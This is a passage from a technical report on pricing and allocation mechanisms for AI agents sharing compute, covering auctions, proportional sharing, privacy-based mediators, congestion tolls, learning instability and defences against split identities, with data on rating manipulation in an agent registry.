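Averaging over the other reports matters even for the uniform-price auction. Suppose bids can be only 2 or 8 cents, there are 500 slots, and an operator wants two slots worth 8 cents each. If 499 of the 1,000 other bids are 8 cents, two honest bids make 501 high bids for 500 slots, so the price is 8 cents and the operator gains nothing. If it submits only one bid, the price falls to 2 cents and it gains 6 cents. But if fewer than 499 of the other bids are high, withholding the second bid loses the operator 6 cents.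 The number of other high bids can be one less than the number of slots in an auction of any size, but this becomes less likely as the auction grows. If every other bid is equally likely to be high or low, it happens about once in 40 auctions with 1,000 other bids and 500 slots, and about once in 400 with 100,000 other bids and 50,000 slots.

These odds depend on bidders being independent, which copies of one language model may not be, and on each bidder being small. Suppose 1,000 independent agents, who value a slot at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents, compete with a fleet for 800 slots. The fleet could use 400 slots, each worth 8 cents to it. If it bids honestly, the price is 6 cents and the fleet gains $8. If it asks for only 300 slots, the price falls to 5 cents and it gains $9. The other 100 slots go to agents that value them at 5 to 6 cents. If there were 100 times as many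 slots and independent agents, and the fleet could use 100 times as many slots, its gain from lying would also be 100 times as large.

Some mechanisms that use no real money also meet the criterion. In the one Peysakhovich and Kroer (2019) analyse in *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact*, participants get equal budgets and report how much they value each item. The mechanism finds prices at which demand equals supply, then gives participants the best bundle within their budget. This resembles the proposal in *Virtual Agent Economies* to start every user's agents with the same amount of virtual currency. Peysakhovich and Kroer prove that the expected gain from lying is at most proportional to 1/n.

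They also show how a well-meant change can destroy this property. To give two groups of people the same mix of items, one version of the mechanism alters the reported values until both groups appear to want the same things. Some people then receive an item they like less than one they could get by pretending to have different tastes, and their gain from pretending does not shrink as the population grows. Another version gives the disadvantaged group a larger budget until the two groups' average satisfaction is equal. This version remains strategy-proof in the large because each participant still gets its best purchase at the going prices.

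### Sharing capacity in proportion to payment

Reporting a value for every possible combination of resources can be a burden. In 1997 the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a mechanism in which each operator submits only the amount it is willing to pay. The platform divides the capacity in proportion to the payments. If a server handles 1,000 requests a minute and operators offer 1,000 cents in total, the price is 1 cent a request, and an operator that offers 50 cents gets 50 requests.

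Kelly proved that this maximises total value if operators take the price as given. An operator then raises its offer until one more request is worth exactly the price. Because all operators face the same price, the last request is worth the same to every operator that gets any. Moving requests from one operator to another therefore cannot raise total value, and no capacity is left over.

A large operator may realise that a higher offer also raises the price of the requests it was already buying. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) analyses operators that take this into account. At equilibrium, an operator with a share s of the capacity stops raising its offer when the value of one more request, multiplied by (1 − s), equals the price. An operator with half the capacity therefore behaves as if requests were worth half their actual value to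 it.

Suppose one large operator values every request at 2 cents, and very many small operators value requests at 1 cent. Total value is highest, at $20, when the large operator gets all 1,000 requests. At equilibrium, the large operator offers $5, the small operators together offer another $5, and the price is 1 cent per request. The large operator gets 500 requests worth $10 to it, and the small operators get 500 worth $5 to them. The total value is $15, three-quarters of the maximum.

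Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the outcome is always at least three-quarters of the maximum, provided each operator's value rises smoothly with its allocation and each extra request is worth no more than the one before. They note that this bound resembles the 4/3 bound on the price of anarchy in road networks, but leave open whether the two are connected.

Their proof also gives a tighter bound when no operator is that large. If the operator that would value one more request the most at equilibrium has a share s, the loss is at most s − s², which is 25 per cent for a share of one-half, 9 per cent for one-tenth and about 1 per cent for one-hundredth. A platform with many small operators can therefore treat Kelly's result as nearly exact, if operators bid as the theory assumes. A later section covers how language models bid.

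The condition on values rules out a job that needs 100 requests and is worthless with 99. The mechanism also needs competition, because a sole operator would get the whole server for any payment above zero. It would always prefer to pay a little less, so no equilibrium exists.

When jobs need several resources, such as a model server and a database, operators can make a separate offer for each. The three-quarters bound still holds, but an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose every job uses both resources equally, and the database can handle more requests than the model server. Some operator will be paying for database capacity it cannot use, so it will cut its offer for the database. Once nobody pays for the database, the platform cannot divide it in proportion to payments. Johari and Tsitsiklis solve this by letting operators request capacity without payment wherever nobody else is paying.

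So far the capacity has been fixed, so Kelly's mechanism allocates a cap. In a follow-up, Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005) consider resources whose cost rises with load. They recount that proportional pricing can then maximise the users' total value minus the cost, again provided that users ignore their own effect on prices.

### Limiting the influence of each report

Some platforms cannot charge agents or tell them what to do, but can collect reports and suggest an action to each, as a navigation app suggests routes. Kearns and colleagues call such a system a weak mediator. Agents may decline to use it, lie to it or ignore its suggestions.

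A simple mediator would calculate an equilibrium from the agents' reports and tell each agent what to do. If all the reports were honest, no agent could gain by ignoring its suggestion. But an agent might gain by lying, because one report can change which equilibrium the mediator finds. As an extreme example, suppose 1,000 agents can trade in either of two marketplaces, and each does best by going where the others go. The mediator chooses the first marketplace if an odd number of agents report urgent jobs, and the second if the number is even. If the honest count is odd, an agent that prefers the second marketplace can bring everyone there by lying about whether its own job is urgent.

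Kearns and colleagues prevent this with a technique from privacy research. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a calculation's possible results. In *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013), Rogers and Roth explain that the ordinary version is too strict here, since the action suggested to an agent has to depend on that agent's own job. They use joint differential privacy, which limits only the effect of an agent's report on the suggestions to everyone else. For any agent, any two reports it might make, any reports from the others and any set B of suggestions to the others, the condition is

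P(suggestions to the others fall in B, given one report) ≤ e^ε × P(the same, given the other report) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers.

This limits the gain from lying as follows, assuming that the other agents are honest and follow their suggestions.

1. If an agent lies and then acts as it likes, it earns at most what its best action would earn against the suggestions the others receive.
2. The lie hardly changes the probabilities of those suggestions. If payoffs range from 0 to U, it raises the expected payoff of the agent's best action by at most about (ε + δ)U.
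3. If the agent had been honest, following its suggestion would have earned within some small amount η of its best action, because the mediator computes an approximate equilibrium.

The gain from lying is therefore at most about η + (ε + δ)U. If payoffs range from 0 to 10 cents, ε is 0.01, η is 0.05 cents and δ is negligible, an agent gains at most about 0.15 cents by lying.

The usual way to hide one report is to add random noise to the totals. With ε at 0.01, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 100 to a count of agents. That would badly distort a count of 200 urgent agents among 1,000, but would hardly affect a count of 200,000 among a million. The mediator therefore works better in large populations, and Kearns and colleagues prove that the approximation error tends to zero as the number of agents grows.

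Their theorem for weak mediators covers congestion games with few alternatives relative to the number of agents. Each agent must have only a small effect on any other, like the thousandth of a minute in the two-server example. Their theorem for other large games requires a "strong" mediator, which can verify the reports of those who use it. Neither theorem assumes that the agents' circumstances are independent, so in this respect both are more robust than strategy-proofness in the large. But the limit applies to one report at a time, so an operator that falsifies ten reports together can have roughly ten times the influence.

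A mediator that only makes suggestions may lead everyone to a wasteful equilibrium. In the original two-server example, it would send all 1,000 agents to the fast server. If the platform can also charge tolls equal to marginal external cost, the best plan becomes an equilibrium that the mediator can suggest. In 2015, Rogers, Roth, Jonathan Ullman and Steven Wu designed a mediator that suggests routes and also sets tolls based on the reported demands. Traffic comes close to the best possible split when agents report honestly and follow its suggestions.

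### Small lies by many agents

Guarantees such as strategy-proofness in the large are stated for one agent at a time and assume that it will not lie for a tiny gain. Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, object that these guarantees do not ensure that any particular share of agents will find honesty optimal. They warn that the outcome may differ substantially from the theory's prediction even if only a small fraction of agents misreport.

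Lying can do damage under the toll based on reported urgency. If the others are honest, an urgent agent saves only 0.009 cents by claiming that a minute is worth 1 cent instead of 10. If 133 of the 200 urgent agents do this, the toll falls to about 0.8 cents, and the only effect is that the platform loses revenue. If more of them lie, background agents start to move to the fast server. If all 200 lie, the toll falls to 0.5 cents, 300 background agents move to the fast server, and the cost of delay rises from $12.00 to $16.50. Delay and toll then total 5.5 cents for each urgent agent, compared with 4 cents if all had been honest. An agent that knew how many others were lying would stop lying before this happened, but it has to report without seeing their reports.

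Nguyen and colleagues propose a stronger condition, uniform strategy-proofness. It requires that, in a large enough population, the probability that no agent can gain from a false report is as close to 1 as the designer likes, whatever the agents' preferences. This probability comes from the mechanism's own random choices, so the condition does not require independent reports.

One mechanism assigns goods, such as places on university courses, without real money. It counts how many agents report each type of preference, then rounds each count up to the next point on an evenly spaced grid with a random starting position. It calculates prices in tokens from the rounded counts and gives each agent the best bundle its tokens can buy. Unless a count is right next to a grid point, no single report can change the prices, so an agent can't get a bundle it likes better by lying.

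Nguyen and colleagues set the distance between grid points to the number of preference types times the square root of the population. They prove that the chance that some agent can affect the prices is at most about 3 divided by that square root. The table gives the results for ten equally common types.

| Agents | Agents of each type | Distance between grid points | Chance that any agent can affect prices |
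|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | At most 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | At most 0.3% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | At most 0.03% |

With 10,000 agents, rounding can almost double a count, so the prices may be far from the efficient ones. With a million, it adds at most 10 per cent. More types make the grid coarser. Agents can rank five services in 120 orders, and with a million agents the grid points would then be 120,000 apart, although the average type would have only about 8,300 members. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the mechanism becomes efficient as the population grows, but a platform with varied users might need an enormous population to get close to efficiency.

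The same rounding would not remove the incentive to lie under the toll. If the platform rounded the number of urgent agents using a random grid with points 32 apart, a single lie would usually leave the toll unchanged, but one time in 32 it would cut the toll by 32 times as much as it would without rounding. An agent that could not see the grid would therefore still save 0.009 cents on average. In the token mechanism, an agent whose lie doesn't change the prices can lose the bundle it wanted, whereas under the toll an urgent agent that understates its urgency keeps its place on the fast server.

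## Adjusting the charge while the agents learn

The theorems behind the charges in earlier sections describe equilibria, but they do not show that agents will reach them. At a toll of 0.5 minutes, 500 agents on each of the two servers is an equilibrium. But an agent that has just started work cannot see what the other 999 will do, so it tries a server, notes how long the job takes and adjusts, while the others do the same. The designer also has to learn what load to aim for, because a platform can measure the delay on its servers but may not know how many agents would give up at a higher price.

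### A charge that follows the current harm

The economist William Sandholm dealt with both problems by letting the charge change with behaviour. To set a standard Pigouvian charge, a planner has to work out the best plan first. In the scheme in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (2002), the planner instead charges drivers for the delay they cause in the current traffic. The planner has to know how delay rises with traffic on each street, but not what a trip is worth to anyone.

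Suppose a server takes x/1000 minutes when x agents use it, and each of 1,000 agents can either run a job there or drop it. The platform sets the charge at x/1000 minutes, the marginal external cost at the current load. If the jobs' values are spread evenly between 0 and 2 minutes of delay, the load settles at 500 and the charge at 0.5 minutes. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 4 minutes, the load settles at 667 and the charge at 0.67 minutes. The rule reaches the best possible load in both cases without the platform knowing what the jobs are worth.

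Sandholm (2005), in *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation*, extends the idea to actions that affect one another in any pattern. Suppose x_j agents choose action j. Each gets a payoff F_j(x), which depends on what everyone is doing, plus a private benefit from the action that the planner cannot see. The charge for action i is

P_i(x) = −Σ_j x_j · ∂F_j/∂x_i

The charge for action i is the total payoff that the agents lose when one more of them chooses i. If an action affects only the agents that choose it, the charge is the familiar toll x·l′(x).

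The proof takes one derivative. Without private benefits, the population's total payoff is Σ_j x_j·F_j(x). One more agent choosing i changes this total by F_i(x) + Σ_j x_j·∂F_j/∂x_i, which equals F_i(x) − P_i(x), the agent's own payoff after the charge. Private benefits add the same amount to the change in the total and to the agent's payoff, so each agent's payoff still equals the amount its choice adds to total welfare. Total welfare is therefore the game's potential, as total cost was in the earlier proof for tolls on routes, except that agents raise it rather than lower it.

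Sandholm allows any learning rule under which actions with higher payoffs tend to gain users, on average across the population, and agents do not all stay put while some of them have a better option. If the total payoff, excluding private benefits, is also concave (shaped like a single hill), the population reaches the best outcome from any starting point.

The charge can also make agents' choices more likely to settle as they learn. A job sent at noon may delay one sent a minute later, but the later job does not delay the earlier one in the same way. Sandholm points out that, because of this asymmetry, a traffic model with a choice of departure times has no potential function, so drivers might never settle down. Adding the charge gives the model a potential function.

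Two of the theorem's conditions matter for AI agents. The planner must know how the agents' actions affect one another, though it need not know their preferences, and private benefits must be simply added to the payoff. The urgent and background agents of earlier sections do not meet the second condition, because urgency multiplies the cost of every minute of delay. The theorem therefore does not rule out Fujishima's example, in which charging the true external cost at each moment fails.

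Once behaviour has settled, the platform can fix the toll at its current level. Sandholm shows that in the 2002 model these fixed tolls bring traffic back to the best pattern after a disturbance. They stay correct only while demand and costs stay the same.

### When learning stops at a local optimum

Total payoff is usually concave when agents crowd one another, but often not when they gain from doing the same thing. Suppose ten agents each choose between an old message format and a new one. An agent using the old format gains 2 cents for every other agent using it, while an agent using the new format gains 3 cents for every other agent using that one. The total is $1.80 if all ten use the old format and $2.70 if all use the new one.

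Each agent's choice now benefits the others, so the charge becomes a subsidy equal to that benefit. While everyone uses the old format, each agent gets 18 cents from it and another 18 cents in subsidy. An agent that switched alone would get nothing. With or without the subsidy, an agent gains by switching only once at least four others have switched.

Sandholm's *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (2005) covers such cases by assuming that agents sometimes make mistakes. One agent at a time reconsiders its choice, and the odds that it picks the worse of two options are e^(−gap/noise), where gap is the difference in payoff and noise sets how often agents err. Sandholm proves that when the noise is small, in the long run agents spend nearly all their time at the most efficient outcome, wherever they started and whatever their preferences.

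Reaching the long-run outcome can take a very long time, though. If the noise is 6 cents, an agent abandons the old format in about one of every 400 reconsiderations when everyone else is using it, and the ten agents need an average of about 59,000 reconsiderations to reach the new format together. If the noise is 3 cents, they need about 43 billion. If a platform already knows which format is better, paying four agents to switch first is a better approach. The theorem is most useful when the platform doesn't know which format is better and its agents experiment a lot.

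### A toll that corrects itself

A platform may not know how strongly agents will react to a toll. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications* (Hankins, Certório et al., 2025) simulates a toll that keeps rising until agents respond. Its example is a road network with two outer routes and a shortcut that makes everyone slower (Braess's paradox). If a share s of the drivers use the shortcut and the rest divide evenly between the outer routes, the shortcut takes 7 + 3s minutes and each outer route takes 8 + s. The average time is 8 + 2s² minutes, which is lowest when nobody uses the shortcut. Without a toll, half the drivers use it and everyone takes 8.5 minutes.

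The toll applies only to the shortcut and follows this rule:

rate of change of the toll = share using the shortcut − toll/100

If the drivers start from the equilibrium without a toll, the adjustment goes as follows.

1. The toll starts at zero and rises at a rate of 0.5, because half the drivers are on the shortcut.
2. The shortcut now costs more than the outer routes, and drivers begin to leave it.
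3. As they leave, the toll rises more slowly. If it goes too high and the shortcut empties, it falls by 1 per cent per unit of time until some drivers return.
4. The toll stops changing when it is 100 times the share on the shortcut. Drivers stop moving when all the routes cost the same, so 7 + 3s + 100s = 8 + s.

The solution is s = 1/102, so about 1 per cent of drivers stay on the shortcut and pay a toll of 0.98. The average journey takes 8.0002 minutes. In Hankins and colleagues' terms, the average payoff rises from −8.5 to almost −8.

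The designer does not need to know exactly how much drivers dislike paying. If a toll deterred them only half as much, the toll would rise further, and the share on the shortcut would settle at about 2 per cent instead of 1.

But the designer has to know that the shortcut should be empty. If it were a minute faster, the best plan would put a quarter of the drivers on it, with a toll of 1.5 and an average journey of 7.875 minutes. The same rule would charge 1.96 and cut the share to 2 per cent, for an average of 7.98 minutes. That is still much better than the 9 minutes with no toll. Most shared servers resemble this second case, since a platform wants agents to use them up to a point.

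Hankins and colleagues prove convergence for a broad family of learning rules. Under one rule, agents move between two routes at a rate proportional to the difference in payoff. Under another, agents consider only routes with above-average payoffs. They also simulated three rules from different starting points, with and without a tendency to jump straight to the best current route, and all the simulations converged. Like Sandholm's main theorem, the proof describes a very large population that changes smoothly over time.

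### Putting the charge into the agent's reward

In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) used a traffic simulator to test the effect of subtracting a charge from each agent's reward during training. Each day, twenty-two simulated drivers chose between a short route, on which they had to give way at a junction, and a slightly longer one, on which they had priority. After 200 simulated days, all had settled on the short route. Ten then switched to self-driving vehicles, which had to learn a route for themselves, while the other twelve stopped adapting.

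In the baseline runs, a vehicle's reward depended only on its own travel time. In the other runs, it also lost reward for delaying other vehicles. Psarou and colleagues measured that delay by rerunning the simulated day without the vehicle and comparing the other vehicles' travel times. The table gives average travel times in seconds for three standard learning algorithms over the last 100 days, when the vehicles had stopped learning.

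| Algorithm | Vehicles, own time only | Human drivers | Vehicles, with charge for delay to all | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 70.3 | 59.2 | 51.7 |

Charging vehicles only for the delay they caused other self-driving vehicles worked about as well. Adding random variation to the traffic did not change the pattern. In some runs, charged vehicles were close to the best choice of routes after as few as 100 days.

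This is evidence that a charge can speed up learning, not that it can correct an inefficient equilibrium. In this network, the selfish equilibrium has everyone on the short route, which is already the best plan, but the selfish vehicles had failed to find it. The charge was also far from the Pigouvian amount. Psarou and colleagues compressed each delay to a score between −1 and 1, so a very long delay counted for little more than a moderate one, and then multiplied the total by 200.

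On a model of the real road network of Saint-Arnoult, where the selfish equilibrium and the best plan differ, the charge barely reduced travel time. With 111 travellers, ten of whom used self-driving vehicles, the total fell from 27,494 seconds to 27,489, which is less than the variation between repeated runs without the charge. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs an extra simulation for each vehicle every time a new combination of routes comes up. Ten vehicles with two routes each have 1,024 combinations, which could require 10,240 extra runs.

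In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied a larger population with a charge that can be calculated without simulation. Their 640 agents live on a ring of 64 locations. There are 448 "cooperators", which produce a resource everyone consumes, and 192 "defectors", which only consume it. Each agent learns from its own reward whether to stay or to move one step left or right. Cooperators learned to seek out rich locations, which became so crowded that the population was worse off than if everyone had moved at random. Under the charge, each agent pays for the crowding it imposes on the others at its location.

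The table gives total welfare, not counting the toll as a cost, after 200 rounds of training. Random movement scores about 2,199. The learning rate controls how much each new experience changes an agent's estimates.

| Cooperators' learning rate | Defectors' learning rate | Welfare without toll | Welfare with toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,977 | 2,203 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1,783 | 2,176 |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 1,599 | 2,193 |
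| 0.05 | 0 (random movement) | 1,759 | 2,038 |
| 0.2 | 0.00625 | 781 | 1,617 |

The toll helped in every condition, but the same formula recovered between about three-fifths and all of the loss, depending on how fast the two groups learned. A platform will rarely know how fast its agents learn. The toll also left out how an agent's movements affect the supply of the resource, so it was not a complete Pigouvian charge.

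Sometimes nobody can write down a formula for the harm. An early answer was to let a program find the rates by trial and error. In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a central "tax planner" that observed everything the agents did and set a tax rate and an allowance rate for each. The planner's reward was the sum of the agents' rewards. In one test, five agents earned rewards for picking apples, but apples grew only if some agent cleaned up waste, and cleaning earned nothing. The planner learned to tax the pickers and give allowances to the cleaners, and the agents divided the work between them. The tests had only two to five agents, and the planner needs to see every action, which would be hard to arrange on a platform with thousands of operators. The supporting theorem also leaves out how the agents influence one another, which is the main difficulty when many of them learn at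 once.

### When agents react too strongly

Sandholm's main theorem and the feedback toll assume that behaviour changes smoothly. Software agents can change their behaviour all at once, and if each makes a large correction, together they overshoot.

Suppose 1,000 agents share two identical servers, A and B, each of which takes x/1000 minutes when x agents use it. The best plan is 500 on each, and this is also the equilibrium without any toll. Every agent picks a server at random, with odds that it updates after each round by a common learning rule called multiplicative weights:

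new odds of choosing A = old odds × e^(η × (delay on B − delay on A))

The step size η sets how strongly an agent reacts to a one-minute difference in delay. The table shows how the expected number of agents on server A changes, starting from 600.

| Round | Agents on A, step size 1 | Agents on A, step size 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 551 | 311 |
| 2 | 526 | 813 |
| 3 | 513 | 92 |
| 4 | 506 | 931 |
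| 5 | 503 | 71 |
| 6 | 502 | 929 |

The load settles at 500 with a step size of 1, but with a step size of 6 it eventually keeps swinging between 71 and 929. In both columns agents always shift towards the faster server, as Sandholm's condition requires, but in the second so many move at once that it becomes the slower one. Total delay with the larger step size is 869 agent-minutes a round instead of 500.

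Higher demand has the same effect as a larger step. If 6,000 agents with a step size of 1 use these servers, every difference in delay is six times as large, so the shares are the same as in the right-hand column. In this example, the load settles only if the step size multiplied by the number of agents is below 4,000. A load that has been stable for months can therefore start to oscillate when the population grows, even if no agent changes how it learns.

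*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) had already linked fixed step sizes to cycles and chaos as well as convergence. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) proves that a large enough population no longer converges, even with only two routes whose delays rise linearly and a price of anarchy of exactly 1. From almost every starting point, the average cost over time approaches the worst possible value as the population grows. In the two-server example, total delay is 1.74 times the minimum with 6,000 agents and 1.97 times with 10,000. The ratio approaches 2, the value it would have if all the agents used the same server every round.

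The swings in the example are regular because the servers are identical. *The route to chaos in routing games* shows that if the equilibrium split is uneven, a large enough population becomes chaotic, meaning tiny differences in the starting point lead to quite different paths. The paper extends its results to more routes, steeper delays, agents large enough to affect the load, and mixed populations. Reducing learning rates over time does not remove the problem if the population keeps growing to match.

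A correct toll can cause the instability. On these servers, a toll equal to the current marginal external cost is x/1000 minutes, the same as the delay. It doesn't change the equilibrium, but it doubles the cost difference that agents react to. With 3,000 agents and a step size of 1, the load settles without the toll but swings between about 210 and 2,790 with it, and total delay rises from 4,500 agent-minutes to about 7,800. A fixed toll, equal on both servers, would not cause these swings. The effect depends on the setting, since Zhang and Zhao's toll also effectively doubled the cost of crowding, but there it spread the agents out.

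### Keeping the adjustment stable

A platform usually cannot choose how strongly agents react, but it can choose how fast its prices change. In the last example, suppose the toll on each server moves only a tenth of the way towards the current marginal external cost each round. Starting with 1,800 of the 3,000 agents on server A and equal tolls, the load goes to 1,355, then 1,527, then 1,468, and settles at 1,500. But the toll also responds slowly to real changes in demand. It takes 22 rounds to close 90 per cent of the gap, and a rate limit has to protect the server in the meantime.

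Adjusting prices slowly cannot help if agents overreact to the delays themselves, as the 6,000 agents did without any toll. In that case, the platform can limit how many agents change server at once. If at most 300 of the 6,000 may do so in a round, a load that starts at 3,500 falls to 3,200 and then alternates between 2,900 and 3,200. The load still oscillates, but total delay stays within half a per cent of the minimum. The platform can also spread out the agents' decisions. If a randomly chosen sixth of them reconsidered in each round, small disturbances would die away. Announcing new prices to everyone at the same instant instead encourages agents to reconsider all at once.

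Capping each price change also protects against faulty measurements, because one wrong reading can then move the toll only slightly. Ethereum's automatic fee, described in a later section, has such a cap.

A platform has to notice the problem before any of this can help, and averages can hide it. In the example with 1,000 agents and a step size of 6, each server has an average load of 500, exactly as in the best plan. An operations team that looked only at hourly averages would see nothing wrong, so it should also record total delay and the highest load in each period, measured often enough to catch the swings. The order of the readings can give some warning before a growing population becomes unstable. With 3,500 agents and a step size of 1, the load still settles, but each small deviation is followed by one in the opposite direction about three-quarters as large. Peaks matter most when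 a server fails above a certain load. If each server in the 1,000-agent example failed above 900 agents, one of them would fail in every round, even though the average load on each is 500.

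## Preventing split identities and coordinated agents from defeating the charge

A platform can measure the load on its servers, but it usually bills accounts without knowing who controls them. An operator can open many accounts and pretend that each belongs to a different agent. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and each such account is a split identity.

Suppose a platform wants to restrain heavy users, so it charges an account q²/100 cents for q requests a day. One account that sends 100 requests pays 100 cents. Splitting the same database load across ten accounts reduces the total to 10 cents, because each account sends 10 requests and pays 1 cent. If the platform also gives every account ten free requests a day, the ten accounts pay nothing.

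A fee for each account limits the splitting but doesn't restore the rising tariff. If an account costs 1 cent a day to keep, an operator with 100 requests pays least with 10 accounts, a total of 20 cents. One with 10,000 requests pays least with 1,000 accounts, a total of $20. Both pay 0.2 cents a request, so the heavy user no longer faces a higher price.

### Which tariffs reward splitting

Let T(q) be the bill for q requests from one account. An operator gains by splitting a + b requests between two accounts if T(a) + T(b) is less than T(a + b), and two operators gain by merging their accounts if it is more. To remove both incentives, T(a) + T(b) must equal T(a + b) for all a and b. Adding requests one at a time then gives T(q) = q × T(1), so the only tariff that removes both incentives is a constant price per request.

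| Rule | What it rewards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant price per request | Neither | 100 requests at 1 cent cost $1 from any number of accounts |
| Tariff that rises with an account's use | Splitting | 100 requests cost 100 cents from one account, 10 cents from ten |
| Rate limit on each account | Splitting | 50 accounts with buckets of 100 tokens can send 5,000 requests at once |
| Equal shares of capacity | Splitting | One of 100 operators opens 99 extra accounts and gets half the capacity |
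| Volume discount | Merging | At 1 cent for the first 100 requests and half a cent after that, ten operators with 100 requests each save $4.50 by sharing an account |
| Toll discount for fleets | Merging, real or pretended | Separate operators claim to be one fleet |

Giving each account an equal share of capacity can lead operators to compete by opening more accounts. If all 100 operators open 99 extra accounts, each operator still gets a hundredth of the capacity, but the platform has 10,000 accounts to manage.

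A fleet's toll excludes the delay its agents cause one another, so separate operators can reduce or avoid the toll by falsely claiming a common owner. If the 1,000 agents in the original two-server example had separate operators but all claimed the same owner, the platform would set the toll to zero and lose its entire benefit.

Refunding toll revenue in equal shares also rewards operators for splitting into many accounts. In the two-server example, an operator with one working agent and 1,000 empty accounts would collect half the revenue. To prevent this, the platform has to verify who owns the accounts or spend the money on something that benefits everyone, such as more capacity.

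A platform can raise the price per request as total load rises, provided that every account pays the same price at any given moment. Splitting requests among several accounts doesn't change the total load, so it doesn't change the combined bill.

### False names in auctions

Split identities are also a problem for a platform that auctions capacity. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) defines a mechanism as false-name-proof if each bidder does best by reporting its true values from a single identity, whatever the others do. The definition assumes that bidders can invent identities but cannot impersonate a real rival, and that the auctioneer doesn't know which identities belong to the same bidder.

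Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which charge each bidder for the loss it causes the others, are not false-name-proof, meaning a bidder can sometimes gain by using several accounts. Suppose a platform sells one slot on a model server and one on a database. An operator values each slot at 7 cents, and a rival will pay 12 cents for the pair but nothing for one alone. Bidding from one account, the operator wins both slots and pays 12 cents. If it bids 7 cents for each slot from separate accounts, it still wins both, but each account pays only the rival's 12-cent loss minus the other account's 7-cent gain, for a total of 10 cents.

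In that example the slots still go to the right bidder. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, give an example where the items go to the wrong one. One bidder values a pair of items at $100 and another values it at $80. The second bidder enters under two names and bids $80 under each, for a different item each time. It wins both items and pays $20 under each name, or $40 in total.

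Another trick uses a name that the bidder later abandons. Suppose one bidder offers $100 for items A and B together, a second offers $40 for A, and a third values B at $20. The third bidder would lose if it bid honestly. Instead it bids $100 for A under one name and $60 for B under another. It wins both items, owing $40 for A and nothing for B. It then abandons the first name without paying and keeps B for free. Collecting the money before the auction would prevent this.

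Yokoo and colleagues proved that no mechanism for selling combinations of goods can be both false-name-proof and always efficient. The proof needs only two slots, and a numerical version follows.

1. Operator A wants only the first slot and C wants only the second, each at 10 cents. B wants both or nothing, at 12 cents. The efficient choice is to serve A and C.
2. A would still win if it claimed a value of 2.1 cents, because 2.1 + 10 is more than 12. It would then pay at most 2.1 cents. So the mechanism cannot charge A more than 2.1 cents when it honestly reports 10, or A would lie. The same applies to C.
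3. Now suppose A and C are absent, and one operator values each slot at 10 cents. It could pose as A and C and pay at most 4.2 cents. A false-name-proof mechanism must therefore charge it no more than 4.2 cents when it bids honestly from one account.
4. Finally, suppose the operator values each slot at only 5 cents. B should win, since 12 is more than 10. But the operator can claim 10 cents for each slot, win both and pay at most 4.2 cents for slots worth 10 to it. It gains by lying, so no such mechanism exists.

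A designer can make an auction false-name-proof by giving up some efficiency. If the platform sold the two slots only as a pair, to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, an extra identity could only raise the price. But with A, B and C as bidders, B would win and the slots would produce 12 cents of value instead of 20.

The conflict disappears for many ordinary sales of capacity. Yokoo and colleagues show that Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments are false-name-proof when a new bidder adds less value the more bidders are already present. This holds for identical units if each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Suppose an operator values the first of two identical slots at 10 cents and the second at 6, and a rival values one slot at 5. The operator pays a total of 5 cents for both slots if it bids from one account, because it keeps out only the rival, but 5 cents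 for each slot if it splits its bid between two accounts. The platform has to reject bids that violate the condition on extra units, such as a bid for two slots or nothing, because one such bid can make false names profitable for another bidder.

Even then, operators can pay less by merging. If the two slots went to separate operators, each would pay 5 cents, and they could save 5 cents by posing as one. False-name-proofness doesn't prevent this because it covers only a single bidder pretending to be several.

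Voting is harder to protect than an auction. If a platform let accounts vote on whether to lower a cap, an operator could create enough accounts to win. According to Conitzer and Yokoo, the best false-name-proof rule for two options is to choose an option if every vote is for it and flip a coin otherwise. Under that rule, if a hundred operators wanted the lower cap and one didn't, a coin flip would decide.

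The platform can also verify identities only where false ones would matter. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* proposes using the bidders' reports to decide which groups of bidders to check, and discarding some of a group's reports if the check finds that the same agent submitted them. In the auction for a model server and a database, the platform might check only whether the two accounts that together outbid the rival have the same owner.

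### How common split identities are

The best evidence on AI agents comes from ERC-8004, a set of public blockchain registries where anyone can register an agent and rate other agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

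Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers whose first money came from a common source as possibly sharing an operator.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents left with no rating after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
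| Median cost of lifting an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

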